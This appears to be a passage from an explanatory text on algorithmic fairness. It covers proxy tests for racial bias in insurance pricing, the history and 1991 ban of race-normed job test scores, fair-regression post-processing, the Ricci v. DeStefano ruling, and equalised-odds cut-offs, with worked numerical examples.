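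*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) describes a test that the state's Division of Insurance drafted for life insurers in 2023. Insurers estimate each applicant's race from first name, surname and address, using a variant of the method that lenders use. They then check whether race is related to the outcome, with or without a few approved controls. The draft recommends logistic regression for approval, which is a yes-or-no outcome, and linear regression for the premium per $1,000 of cover. An insurer passes if the effect of race is not statistically significant, or if it is below 5 percentage points for approvals or 5% of the average premium.

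The draft also contains a test to find the variables responsible. The insurer fits the same regression twice, once without race and once with it:

$$P_i = \mu + \phi W_i + \gamma X_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad P_i = \mu' + \phi' W_i + \kappa A_i + \gamma' X_i + \varepsilon_i'.$$

Here $P_i$ is the premium, $W_i$ the variable under suspicion, such as a credit measure, $X_i$ the traditional factors and $A_i$ race. If adding race to the regression changes the coefficient on $W$, then $W$ was partly a proxy for race. In the earlier example, where the protected characteristic is sex, a regression on claims would give the trait a coefficient of 100 if sex is left out and 40 if it is included. The US Federal Trade Commission used the same idea in 2007 to study credit scores in car insurance.

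The test works less well for approvals than for premiums. Suppose an insurer approves 50% of white applicants without a trait and 90% of those with it. For Black applicants, the figures are 10% and 50%. The two groups are the same size and half of each has the trait, so the trait is unrelated to race. Within each group, the trait multiplies the odds of approval by 9. In the combined data, approval rises from 30% to 70%, which multiplies the odds by only 5.4. A logistic regression coefficient is the logarithm of this multiplier, so the trait's coefficient rises from 1.69 to 2.20 when the insurer adds race to the model.

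The draft would count that shift as evidence against a harmless trait. A linear regression on premiums avoids this problem, because adding race doesn't change the coefficient of a trait unrelated to race. The method therefore suits continuous outcomes better than discrete ones, which is unusual.

### Thirty-four insurers in Illinois

Huang and Hooker argue that the usual way of judging such tests is also wrong. A standard error measures how much an estimate might vary by chance, and the usual formula assumes that the outcome contains random noise. A quoted premium contains none, because the same customer gets the same quote every time. The regression's errors come from the difference between the insurer's complicated formula and the auditor's simple one. Huang and Hooker therefore use a standard error formula that doesn't assume random noise.

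The correction matters most when an auditor compares coefficients from two regressions on the same quotes. The usual approach treats the two estimates as independent, but they are correlated. If each has a standard error of 10, the difference between them has a standard error of 14.1 when they are independent, but only 1.4 when their correlation is 0.99. By overstating the standard error, the usual approach can miss a real shift in the coefficient.

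Huang and Hooker also reverse the burden of proof. Under Colorado's draft, an insurer with a gap of 8% and a margin of error of 9 percentage points passes because the gap isn't statistically significant. Huang and Hooker would pass an insurer only if the whole range of plausible gaps lies within the tolerance. This insurer's range runs from −1% to 17%, so the verdict would be "insufficient information" and the auditor would have to collect more data.

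They applied both ideas to car insurance quotes that the news organisation ProPublica had collected from 34 Illinois insurers across 923 zip codes. Every quote was for the same customer, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry. The average quote was $482 in zip codes where most residents belong to minorities, 35% higher than the $356 average elsewhere. The average cost of claims was only 12% higher.

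After controlling for claims costs and for whether the zip code was in Chicago, premiums in minority areas were still $34 to $158 a year higher, depending on the insurer. To pass, an insurer needed a gap of no more than 5% of the average premium, about $18.50, and a ratio between premiums in the two kinds of area that met the four-fifths limit. All 34 insurers failed, 17 of them only on the dollar gap. The four-fifths limit comes from hiring and is loose for prices, since it allows one group to pay 25% more.

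Huang and Hooker then tested whether the coefficient on claims costs changed when they added the areas' racial make-up. They flagged an insurer if the change was larger than 10% and statistically significant, which requires a test statistic above 1.645.

| Insurer | Extra premium in minority areas | Shift in coefficient | Test statistic, usual formula | Test statistic, corrected | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
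| Metropolitan Property & Casualty | $158 | 12.5% | 1.34 | 15.73 | Yes |
| Farmers Automobile | $127 | 22.2% | 1.07 | 12.59 | Yes |
| Geico Indemnity | $70 | 10.2% | 0.58 | 7.09 | Yes |
| Garrison Property & Casualty | $34 | 7.8% | 0.32 | 4.00 | No |

None of the 34 shifts was significant with the usual formula. With the corrected formula, all 34 were significant, and 16 insurers exceeded the 10% limit. Huang and Hooker chose that limit themselves, and Geico Indemnity only just exceeded it.

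These results are better evidence about the statistical method than about the insurers. The insurance industry disputed ProPublica's original analysis because the claims data for each zip code combined the costs of different insurers. The data also covered 2012 to 2014, while the quotes were from 2017. Huang and Hooker had only two control variables and one type of customer, and they compared neighbourhoods, not individuals. They tested the state's measure of claims costs as a proxy for race because the public data contained no other rating factor. A regulator with access to the insurers' own variables could run the same test on each of them to find out which ones are proxies for race.

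## Race-adjusted test scores and fair regression: correcting a score after it is computed

The discrimination-free premium charges men and women with the same traits the same price, but the average man still pays more. The most direct way to remove the gap between group averages is to convert each person's score according to their group. The US government did this with job applicants' test scores in the 1980s, until Congress banned it in 1991. Almost thirty years later, statisticians proved that nearly the same conversion is the most accurate way to make numerical predictions satisfy demographic parity.

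### Percentiles within racial groups

The US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, supports the state offices that refer job seekers to employers. For decades it had offered these offices the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test of reasoning, perception and coordination. By 1980 the agency's research suggested that the test could predict performance in almost any job. But on average, Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. Gottfredson (1994), in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, reports that the agency feared employers would avoid a test that exposed them to disparate impact claims.

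It therefore gave the state offices new conversion tables. An office combined an applicant's results into a raw score for each of five families of jobs. It then converted each raw score to a percentile within the applicant's group, using separate tables for Black applicants, Hispanic applicants and everyone else. For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th. The office referred people from the highest percentile down, and employers saw the percentile but not the group.

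Applicants did not know about the conversion. Reason's *Civil Rights*, a hostile account, describes a man who took the test in Virginia in 1989. According to his handout, a score of 50 meant he had done better than 49% of test-takers nationwide, but the tables compared him only with his own group.

By 1989 at least one office in each of 40 states used the system, according to the National Academies' *The VG-GATB Program*. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test* (1991) reported that about 600,000 people took the test each year. The Justice Department had threatened to sue, and in 1986 the Employment Service agreed not to expand the system until a National Academy of Sciences committee had reviewed it. The threat shocked some employers, who had understood that a government system would protect them from discrimination claims.

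### The committee's case for adjusting scores

In its 1989 report, the committee estimated the correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings at about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The National Academies' chapter on score adjustment, *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, illustrates the consequences with 136 carpenters who were already working in the job when they took the test.

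| Job performance | White, failed test | White, passed | Black, failed test | Black, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 11 | 60 | 8 | 8 |
| Poor | 11 | 9 | 24 | 5 |

Half of the white carpenters who failed the test were good at the job, compared with a quarter of the Black carpenters who failed. By this comparison, the test favoured Black carpenters. But 15% of the good white carpenters failed, compared with 50% of the good Black ones. This second comparison concerns true positive rates, one of the two rates that equalised odds requires to be equal across groups. The committee pointed out that the groups can be equal on both comparisons only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups don't differ.

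The committee gave more weight to the second comparison. It argued that a test's inaccuracy should not fall most heavily on groups already burdened by discrimination, and it estimated how little an adjustment would reduce accuracy. If offices referred the top 20% of majority applicants by raw score, the same cut-off would refer only 4% of minority applicants. Within-group percentiles would raise that to 20%, while the correlation between scores and job performance would fall from 0.22 to 0.20. If the test overpredicted minority workers' performance, as some studies suggested, the correlation would fall more, from 0.23 to 0.18. The committee considered a small fall trivial for an employer who hires one applicant in three, but not for one who hires one in ten or twenty.

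The committee also described a smaller, "performance-based" adjustment. If $m$ is the gap between the group averages and $r$ is the correlation between score and performance, the office adds $(1-r^2)m$ to each minority score. At a correlation of 0.3, this removes 91% of the gap. At 0.8 it would remove 36%, and with a perfect test it would remove nothing. This adjustment is meant to give equal scores to people who perform equally well, which is similar to equalised odds, but for numerical scores. Within-group percentiles are meant to achieve demographic parity. The two methods gave almost the same results only because the test scores were weakly correlated with performance.

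The National Academies' *Central Recommendations* endorsed continued adjustment but recommended giving employers two scores: the applicant's percentile within their racial group, with the group named, and the chance that the applicant would be better than average at the job. A Black applicant at the 84th percentile and a white applicant at the 50th would both have shown a chance of 50%. It also suggested referring everyone who qualified under either the raw or the adjusted ranking. No white applicant would then lose a referral, though each would compete against more people.

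Gottfredson objects that the test's errors hurt low scorers of every race, while the adjustment helped every Black and Hispanic applicant and nobody else. It also helped high scorers most, because offices that refer the highest scorers first reach them soonest. These are good objections to justifying the adjustment as a repair for individual errors, and the committee itself acknowledged that the errors are tied to low scores, not race. The objections are weaker if the aim is to give good workers in each group the same chance. Gottfredson is right that choosing that aim is a political decision, but choosing to rank everyone by raw score is a political decision too.

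### What Congress banned

According to Gottfredson, the committee's reasoning appeared in the legislative history of a civil rights bill that the president vetoed in 1990. When that language became public, the sponsors of the 1991 bill were already struggling to deny that they were proposing quotas, and they accepted a ban on adjusted scores. The ban took effect on 21 November 1991 as part of Title VII.

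Section 2000e-2(l) of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* forbids adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cut-off scores for them, or "otherwise" altering their results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban covers employers, employment agencies and unions when they select or refer people for jobs or promotions. Under the definitions in *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, an employer must have at least 15 employees, and public bodies are included.

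The subsection contains no exception for good motives, small adjustments or weak tests, so all of the committee's proposals for adjusting scores by race became unlawful. The committee had also recommended raising military veterans' scores by 5 to 10 percentile points, but veteran status isn't on the subsection's short list of characteristics.

The statute does not define "test". The score from an online assessment seems clearly covered, even if a machine learning model calculates it. A model's ranking of CVs is less certain to count as a test. This may matter little in practice, because Title VII's general ban on treating applicants differently by race or sex would still apply.

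The same 1991 law added the disparate impact claim to the text of Title VII. An employer whose test rejects most Black applicants can therefore face a disparate impact claim but can't remove the disparity by converting the scores. The employer has to defend the test as job-related or use a different one.

### Fair regression

In *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) asked which predictions of an amount have the smallest average squared error among all those that satisfy demographic parity. They assumed that the model is allowed to use each person's group.

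The answer is a form of post-processing with three steps. The developer takes the finished model's prediction for a person and finds the person's rank within their own group. The developer then reads off the prediction at that rank in every group. Finally, the developer averages those predictions, weighting each group by its share of the population. If $f(x,a)$ is the original prediction for a person with traits $x$ in group $a$, $F_a$ gives the share of group $a$ at or below a value, and $p_b$ is the share of people in group $b$, the new prediction is

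$$g(x,a) = \sum_b p_b\, F_b^{-1}\big(F_a(f(x,a))\big).$$

This resembles the feature repair described for Amsterdam's model, but it changes the prediction instead of the inputs and uses a weighted average instead of a median.

In the example with six people, each group makes up half of the population. The lowest score is 50 in group A and 40 in group B, so the lowest scorer in each group receives the average, 45.

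| Rank in group | Score in A | Score in B | New score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Middle | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Highest | 70 | 60 | 65 |

Both groups end with scores of 45, 55 and 65. One person in each group originally scored 60. The person in group A drops to 55 because 60 was the middle score in that group, while the person in group B rises to 65.

The distribution of the new scores is called a Wasserstein barycentre. The Wasserstein distance measures how far people's scores have to move to turn one group's distribution into another's. The barycentre is the distribution that all the groups can reach with the least total movement, counting squared distances and weighting by group size. Here everyone moves 5 points. If B kept its scores and every member of A moved 10 points, the distributions would also match, but the average squared change would be 50 instead of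 25.

The method works with any existing model. To estimate the ranks, the developer needs people's traits and groups but not their actual outcomes, which a lender or employer may not know for years. Chzhen and colleagues also prove a limit on how unequal the results can be, whatever the quality of the original model. With data on 10,000 people from the smaller group, the largest gap between groups at any cut-off should be no more than about 6 percentage points on average.

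### The same ranking on a different scale

A within-group percentile also depends only on a person's rank in their group. Like fair regression, it keeps the order within each group and removes the differences between groups. In the six-person example, it would tie the two groups' lowest scorers, their middle scorers and their highest scorers. Fair regression puts people in the same order, so an employer filling jobs from the top would choose the same people under both methods, if both used the same comparison groups.

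A percentile has no unit, so the Employment Service could use it to rank applicants but not to set anyone's pay. Fair regression instead returns an amount on the original scale, such as a salary or a premium. It also leaves the overall average unchanged, so a company's total pay bill or premium income stays the same.

Group sizes matter only in fair regression. If A made up 75% of the population, the new scores would be 47.5, 57.5 and 67.5. Members of A would lose 2.5 points, members of B would gain 7.5, and the percentiles would not change.

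Both methods depend on the right comparison group. The Employment Service took its tables from workers across the country, who could differ from the applicants for a particular job. When the committee applied the tables to workers in 72 jobs, a cut-off that accepted half of the majority workers accepted 55% of the minority workers in the median job. Fair regression would make the same kind of error if a company estimated ranks from last year's applicants and this year's were different.

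### What parity costs in accuracy

If the groups' actual outcomes differ on average, predictions that satisfy parity can't all be right. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proves how large the errors must be. With $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction and $Y$ for the actual outcome,

$$E\big[|\hat{Y}-Y| \,\big|\, A=a\big] + E\big[|\hat{Y}-Y| \,\big|\, A=b\big] \;\ge\; \big|E[Y \mid A=a] - E[Y \mid A=b]\big|.$$

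The average errors in the two groups must add up to at least the gap between their average outcomes. If the six original scores were all correct, that gap would be 10. Fair regression makes an average error of 5 in each group, so its total is the minimum. Leaving A's scores unchanged and raising every score in B by 10 would give the same total, so the theorem doesn't determine how the errors are divided between the groups.

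Most of the error can fall on a small group without much effect on overall accuracy. If A made up 90% of the population, fair regression would change the scores of A's members by 1 point and those of B's members by 9, but the average error would be only 1.8. Zhao therefore recommends weighting each group's error equally, which makes the average 5 in this example.

A larger error can help or hurt a group. Members of B gain 9 if the scores are salaries, but pay 9 more than they cost to insure if the scores are insurance premiums. The calculation also treats the recorded outcomes as correct, whereas Chzhen and colleagues accept that the market salaries in their main example may be discriminatory. If they are, some of the apparent error is the correction the developer wanted.

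Zhao tested a neural network on law school data, using a penalty during training to make the two groups harder for the model to distinguish. At the strongest setting, the largest gap between the groups' distributions fell from 0.30 to 0.05, while the overall error rose only from 0.034 to 0.035. The theorem allows this because it sets a minimum for the total error, not for the increase, and an imprecise model's error may already be above that minimum before correction.

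### Partial and stricter versions

A developer who finds full parity too costly can stop part of the way. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, use a weighted average of the original and the fair prediction. If $\varepsilon$ is the share of the original unfairness that may remain, measured in squared distances, the best compromise is

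$$g_\varepsilon = (1-\sqrt{\varepsilon})\,g + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,f.$$

If a quarter of the unfairness is allowed to remain, each score moves halfway to its fully corrected value. The scores become 47.5, 57.5 and 67.5 in group A and 42.5, 52.5 and 62.5 in group B, and the gap falls from 10 to 5. For linear models, Tierny and colleagues also calculate how much of the unfairness comes from the group variable itself and how much from traits that differ between groups. Deleting the group variable removes only the first part.

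Charpentier and colleagues instead require parity only at selected cut-offs. The developer chooses a cut-off $z$ and the share of each group that should fall below it. With one cut-off, the new prediction is the value $y$ that minimises

$$p_a\,\big(y - f(x,a)\big)^2 + \lambda_a\,\mathbf{1}[y < z].$$

The first term penalizes changing the prediction. The second is a penalty for being below the cut-off, and the developer sets $\lambda_a$ so that each group reaches the chosen share. In a group with too many people below the cut-off, those close enough to it move up to it, and everyone else keeps their original score.

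If only a cut-off of 55 matters in the six-person example, raising B's middle score from 50 to 55 is enough for two of three people in each group to pass. The other five scores don't change. But a cut-off of 65 would still select one person from A and nobody from B. In a larger group, the method can erase differences near the cut-off, because people who scored 51 and 54 might both end up with 55.

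Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) use a stricter standard in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would not tend to change had the person belonged to another group. Under their assumptions, this means that among people of equal underlying ability, predictions must have the same distribution in every group. Their method applies the same ranking and averaging separately at each level of ability.

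The table shows eight students with invented grades. The ordinary method ranks each student against their whole group.

| Ability | Group | Predicted grades | Ordinary method | Counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | 80, 70 | 75, 65 | 75, 60 |
| High | B | 70, 50 | 75, 55 | 75, 60 |
| Low | A | 60, 50 | 55, 45 | 60, 45 |
| Low | B | 60, 40 | 65, 45 | 60, 45 |

The ordinary method gives the two groups the same grades overall, but high-ability students in B still do worse than those in A. The counterfactual method removes that difference too.

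Each student's ability is hard to know. Generali Lince and colleagues assume that a known formula can recover it from the data and that ability has the same distribution in every group. The second assumption will be controversial wherever people disagree about why groups differ. The method also needs a lot of data because it divides people into bands of similar ability. The guaranteed upper limit on unfairness is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as many people.

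*Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (Fukuchi, 2025) shows that, under fairly general conditions, the worst-case error falls no faster as the data grow when a developer builds parity into training than when they correct the predictions afterwards. A developer can therefore concentrate on making the ordinary model accurate and convert its predictions at the end. One condition is that the conversion doesn't stretch or compress differences between scores too much. The result also assumes that the model may treat each group differently at decision time, which discrimination law restricts.

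### Where the law leaves room

An American employer choosing among applicants can't use any of these conversions to change test scores by race or sex. Fair regression adjusts the scores, and so does moving them only halfway. Parity at one cut-off has the same effect as using different cut-offs for different groups. The ban depends on what the employer does to the scores, so it still applies if the employer calls the result a better prediction instead of a percentile.

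The 1991 ban covers only selection and referral, so it doesn't apply to setting salaries, the main example in Chzhen and colleagues' paper. But Title VII separately forbids discrimination in pay. If the original scores were salaries in thousands of dollars, two people with a market salary of $60,000 would receive $55,000 and $65,000 because they belonged to different groups, which an employer would find very hard to defend.

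The 1991 ban applies only to employment, but other laws rarely allow similar conversions elsewhere. A lender that converted credit scores by race would treat applicants differently by race, which ECOA forbids. In the EU, an insurer that converted premiums by sex would breach the Gender Directive. In the previous section's example, the model predicts a cost of 240 for men with a certain trait and 140 for women with it. After conversion, every woman with the trait pays 190, while three-quarters of the men with it pay 170.

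The other men with the trait pay 190, purely by chance. Four-fifths of all men have the same prediction of 240, and the algorithm breaks ties by adding a tiny random number to each prediction. These tiny numbers lead to a difference of 20 in premiums. The formula assumes that few people share a prediction, which is often untrue when premiums are based on a handful of traits.

A public agency in the United States must also comply with the Constitution. William Bradford Reynolds, the government's former head of civil rights enforcement, argued that within-group scoring violated the equal protection guarantee as well as Title VII. In Europe, converting a benefit or a risk score by ethnic origin would be direct discrimination unless it met the conditions for positive action.

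The method is easier to use where the law permits different treatment based on the characteristic. For example, an EU insurer could use it to equalise premiums across age groups. A company could also calculate the barycentre to measure how far its predictions are from parity, without changing anyone's result.

Race can also influence how a model is built without the model receiving the person's group at decision time. The committee examined an early example, a lawsuit over Illinois's licensing exam for insurance agents. The Golden Rule Insurance Company sued on behalf of five Black candidates who had failed the exam in 1976. Under the settlement, the test's makers gave preference, where possible, to questions that at least 40% of candidates answered correctly and on which the gap between Black and white candidates was no more than about 15 percentage points. Race influenced the choice of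 questions, but everybody sat the same exam and was scored in the same way.

That procedure fits the wording of the 1991 ban much better than a conversion does, because choosing questions in advance doesn't alter anyone's results. But it reduced the racial gap only modestly. Gaps tend to be smallest on very easy and very hard questions, and the 40% rule excluded the hard ones. The committee also warned that choosing questions to narrow the gap would make the test a worse measure of ability.

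Zhao's penalty, which uses group membership only during training, is a modern equivalent. Each applicant receives only one score, so there is no earlier score to adjust. That defence is weaker if the employer has already scored the same applicants with an ordinary model and replaces that model after seeing the racial gap. The timing matters because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, about a city that discarded exam results.

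Two risks remain even if the employer trains the model in advance. U.S. Code section 2000e-2(m) makes an employment practice unlawful if race was a motivating factor, and a developer adds this kind of penalty because of race. The finished model may also recover an applicant's group from their other traits. If those traits reveal the group perfectly, a flexible model trained for parity can reproduce the barycentre exactly, so two applicants whom an ordinary model would score at 60 again receive 55 and 65. The employer could show that race was not an input, but that might not satisfy a court.

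## The New Haven firefighters' exam and separate cut-offs: changing decisions once results are known

In 2004, the city of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of its firefighters' promotion exams after seeing that almost no minority candidates would be promoted. An employer that replaces a scoring model after seeing the racial gap in its results does much the same thing. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the city's decision was intentional race discrimination. The ruling made the timing of a correction matter in American law, which complicates the usual division of bias mitigation methods into pre-, in- and post-processing.

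### The exams

In late 2003, 118 firefighters took written and oral exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The pass counts come from the Court's opinion.

| Exam and group | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant, white | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | 1.00 |
| Lieutenant, Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 0.54 |
| Lieutenant, Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20.0% | 0.34 |
| Captain, white | 25 | 16 | 64.0% | 1.00 |
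| Captain, Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |
| Captain, Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |

Every minority ratio at the pass mark fails the four-fifths rule, but a later cut-off mattered more. Passing only put a candidate on a ranked list, and the city charter required each vacancy to go to one of the three highest scorers. With eight vacancies for lieutenant, the city could consider only the top ten candidates, who were all white. With seven vacancies for captain, it could consider only the top nine, of whom seven were white and two were Hispanic. At these cut-offs, the impact ratio for Black candidates was zero on both exams.

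The city had tried to make the exams fair. It paid a consultancy $100,000 to write them, and the consultants surveyed extra minority firefighters about the job so that the questions would not favour white candidates by accident. Two of the three assessors on every oral panel belonged to minorities.

When the results came in, some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used them, and others if it didn't. The civil service board split 2–2, so the city did not use the results. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, 17 white and one Hispanic, then sued. One of them, Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, had spent more than $1,000 on study materials and on paying a neighbour to read them onto tape.

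### A strong basis in evidence

The Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. It first found that the city had rejected the results because the highest scorers were white. The city therefore needed a lawful excuse, even if its motive was good.

The city defended its decision by arguing that using the results would have exposed it to a disparate impact claim. The firefighters replied that this could never justify treating people differently by race, or could do so only if the exams really were unlawful. The city and the federal government argued that an honest belief that they were unlawful should be enough. The Court chose a standard in between, requiring an employer to have a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact if it did not act. The Court borrowed the phrase from constitutional cases about government programmes that favour minorities.

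New Haven did not meet this standard, because unequal pass rates establish only the first stage of a disparate impact claim. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact.

One alternative was to change the weights. The written exam counted for 60% of the total and the oral exam for 40%, as the union contract required. The city argued that weights of 30% and 70% would have let it consider two Black candidates for lieutenant and one for captain. Suppose one candidate scores 90 on the written exam and 60 on the oral, and another scores 70 and 85. The first wins by 78 to 76 under the contract's weights, but the second wins by 80.5 to 69 under the 30/70 weights.

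Both formulas treat everyone alike, and the city could have negotiated either of them before the exams. But the Court saw no evidence that the second formula was equally valid, and added that switching to it after the exams could well have broken the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores by race. The Court also considered a proposal to round scores to whole numbers, which would have created more ties and made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible. It said that adopting this proposal after seeing the results, in order to raise minority scores, would have been unlawful.

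An employer that wants to drop a hiring model because of a poor impact ratio therefore needs evidence beyond the ratio. A search among candidate models, like the ones some lenders run, could supply it if it found an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion makes disparate-impact claims harder to win, which also makes it harder for an employer to show a strong basis for fearing one.

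### Before the results and after them

The Court said that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. It described the extra surveys and the mixed panels without objection. But it objected to the city's use of racial statistics once the candidates had results.

Designing a test is only partly like pre-processing and in-processing, just as altering its results is only partly like post-processing. The technical stages describe where a correction acts, while the Court's distinction depends on whether real people already have results. Under the 1991 ban, it also matters whether a person's race changes their score or cut-off.

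| Correction | Stage | Do applicants already have results? | Does the applicant's race set the score or cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight past records, then train a model | Pre-processing | No | No |
| Train with a fairness penalty, then launch | In-processing | No | No |
| Score this year's applicants, retrain with a penalty and rank them again | In-processing | Yes | No |
| Lower the cut-off for everyone before applications open | Post-processing | No | No |
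| Announce separate cut-offs by race before applications open | Post-processing | No | Yes |

The first two corrections resemble designing a test. Retraining the model and ranking the same people again is also in-processing, but it closely resembles what New Haven did. Lowering the cut-off for everyone is post-processing and is the least risky of the five corrections. Separate cut-offs by race are unlawful for employment tests, no matter how early the employer announces them.

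Many models run continuously, so some people will always have results already. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that an employer may still change a model for future applicants. Kim reads *Ricci* as protecting people who relied on an announced test and studied for months to pass it. Few people prepare for a model that reads CVs, and no one is entitled to have an employer keep using the same one. Xiang (2021), in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, agrees that the case doesn't rule out correcting a model after training or release.

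This seems right for future applicants but is less convincing for people the model has already ranked. The Court said the injury arose only "in part" from the candidates' expectations, and it called the city's decision race-based before discussing those expectations. An applicant who had not prepared could still object to losing a place in the ranking for racial reasons.

Xiang also describes a reading in which the Court mainly distrusted a city government under political pressure. On that reading, corrections by private companies would be less suspect. Justice Samuel Alito's separate opinion partly supports this reading, since it details the lobbying by a pastor allied with the mayor. But the majority based its decision on Title VII, which also binds private employers.

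Even the permission to design a fair test may not be secure. Justice Antonin Scalia, who joined the majority, wrote separately that an employer who designs its hiring practices to produce the same result as a quota still discriminates, "just one step up the chain". Reweighting and fairness penalties could fit that description. Scalia also suggested that disparate impact law might survive as a way to expose hidden intent, which is close to the Justice Department's position in 2026.

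### Separate cut-offs and a coin toss

The best-known method for changing a finished model's decisions comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). It chooses cut-offs for each group so that error rates match across groups, without changing the model. The developer needs past records of scores, groups and actual outcomes to choose the cut-offs, but only a person's score and group to apply them.

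Suppose a model scores 20 people in each of two groups, and ten in each group are suitable.

| Score | A, suitable | A, unsuitable | B, suitable | B, unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 70 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 30 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

A single cut-off of 70 selects eight of the ten suitable people in A but only six of the ten in B. Lowering B's cut-off to 50 raises the number of suitable people selected from B to eight. The true positive rates now match, a condition that Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity. Three people in B who scored 50 are selected, while five people in A with the same score are not.

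Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, and these now differ: the model selects one of A's ten unsuitable people and two of B's. No single cut-off for A gives eight suitable people and two unsuitable ones. The solution is to use two cut-offs and a lottery. If $R$ is the score, $u_a$ and $l_a$ are the upper and lower cut-offs for group $a$, and $p_a$ is the chance of selection between them, then

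$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid R=r, A=a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r \ge u_a \\ p_a & \text{if } l_a \le r < u_a \\ 0 & \text{if } r < l_a. \end{cases}$$

For group A, the upper cut-off is 90 and the lower is 50. The six people with a score of 90 get in, and each of the eight people with a score of 70 or 50 has a one-half chance of getting in. Half of those eight are suitable, so on average the lottery adds two suitable and two unsuitable people. Both groups now have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%.

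The coin toss leaves decisions about group B unchanged and makes decisions about A less accurate, with four mistakes on average instead of three. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) criticises the method because equal rates for groups can still leave individuals with chances that depend on their group. Here, everyone in B with 70 points gets in, but anyone in A with 70 has at most an even chance. The paper also points out that the lottery ignores any information in the scores of people between the two cut-offs, so someone in A with 70 can be rejected while someone in A with 50 gets in.

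Hardt and colleagues defend the loss of accuracy as an incentive. Under equalised odds, a model can do no better for any group than it does for the group it predicts worst, so the organisation has a reason to collect better data about that group. Without such a rule, the harm from poor predictions falls on that group, whose members can't improve the model.

They used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 to estimate the cost to a lender, with race as the protected characteristic. The lender in their example makes money on a group of borrowers if at least 82% of them avoid default. The most profitable rule sets a separate cut-off for each race, and the table compares the other rules with it.

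| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The order is more informative than the percentages because the researchers counted a default on any of a person's accounts. That is much more common than a default on one new loan, so a real lender's losses could be quite different.

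They also prove that no method based only on scores, outcomes and groups can tell certain cases apart. In one of their examples, a score uses race itself, or something that reveals it. In another, the score uses only income, which differs by race and does affect repayment. They construct the two cases so that scores, outcomes and groups follow exactly the same pattern, although a court would probably treat the first as direct discrimination and ask for a justification of the second.

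### The American debate over race-aware correction

Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be a kind of affirmative action, because it may change an accurate score based on a person's group. American legal scholars disagree about how many other corrections count as affirmative action.

Most methods for correcting bias need the protected characteristic, but American courts prefer decisions that ignore it. Xiang warns that the law could therefore permit biased models and forbid their correction. In 2019 the federal housing department proposed to protect housing algorithms from disparate impact claims if they used no protected characteristics or close substitutes for them, which would have rewarded developers for not checking for bias. The department dropped the proposal in 2020.

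Xiang proposes asking what caused a disparity. A developer would estimate how a decision would have changed if the employer had perceived the applicant as belonging to another race, then use data on race only to cancel that effect. This approach fits statutes that forbid decisions made "because of" race. But nobody can observe the decision the employer would have made. The estimate also depends on the point at which the imagined change occurs, since a different name on a CV is a much smaller change than a different childhood.

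Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, assume that courts will treat most corrections as affirmative action. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a university admissions system that gave some minority applicants 20 extra points on a 150-point scale. Separate cut-offs have the same effect as extra points. Ho and Xiang look for a defence in government contracting cases, which have allowed explicit numerical preferences. For example, a city could treat a minority firm's bid as lower than it was if the city had strong evidence that it had taken part in discrimination and limited the preference to remedying that discrimination.

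This approach gives developers a reason for correcting scores by a particular amount, which computer science doesn't provide. Suppose a public agency's scores for two groups differ by 10 points, and a study attributes 6 of those points to the agency's own past discrimination. The agency could justify adding 6 points to the lower-scoring group's scores, but not 10.

Few organisations could use this defence. The study would be hard to do well, and a federal appeals court rejected a Defense Department bidding preference because the studies behind it were not robust enough. Kim adds that an agency invites lawsuits by documenting its own discrimination. Ho and Xiang concede that much inequality comes from other institutions and that their approach would not correct it. The defence also doesn't help with employment tests, because the 1991 ban covers them. Ho and Xiang's article and Kim's both predate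 the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions, which made racial preferences of any kind harder to defend.

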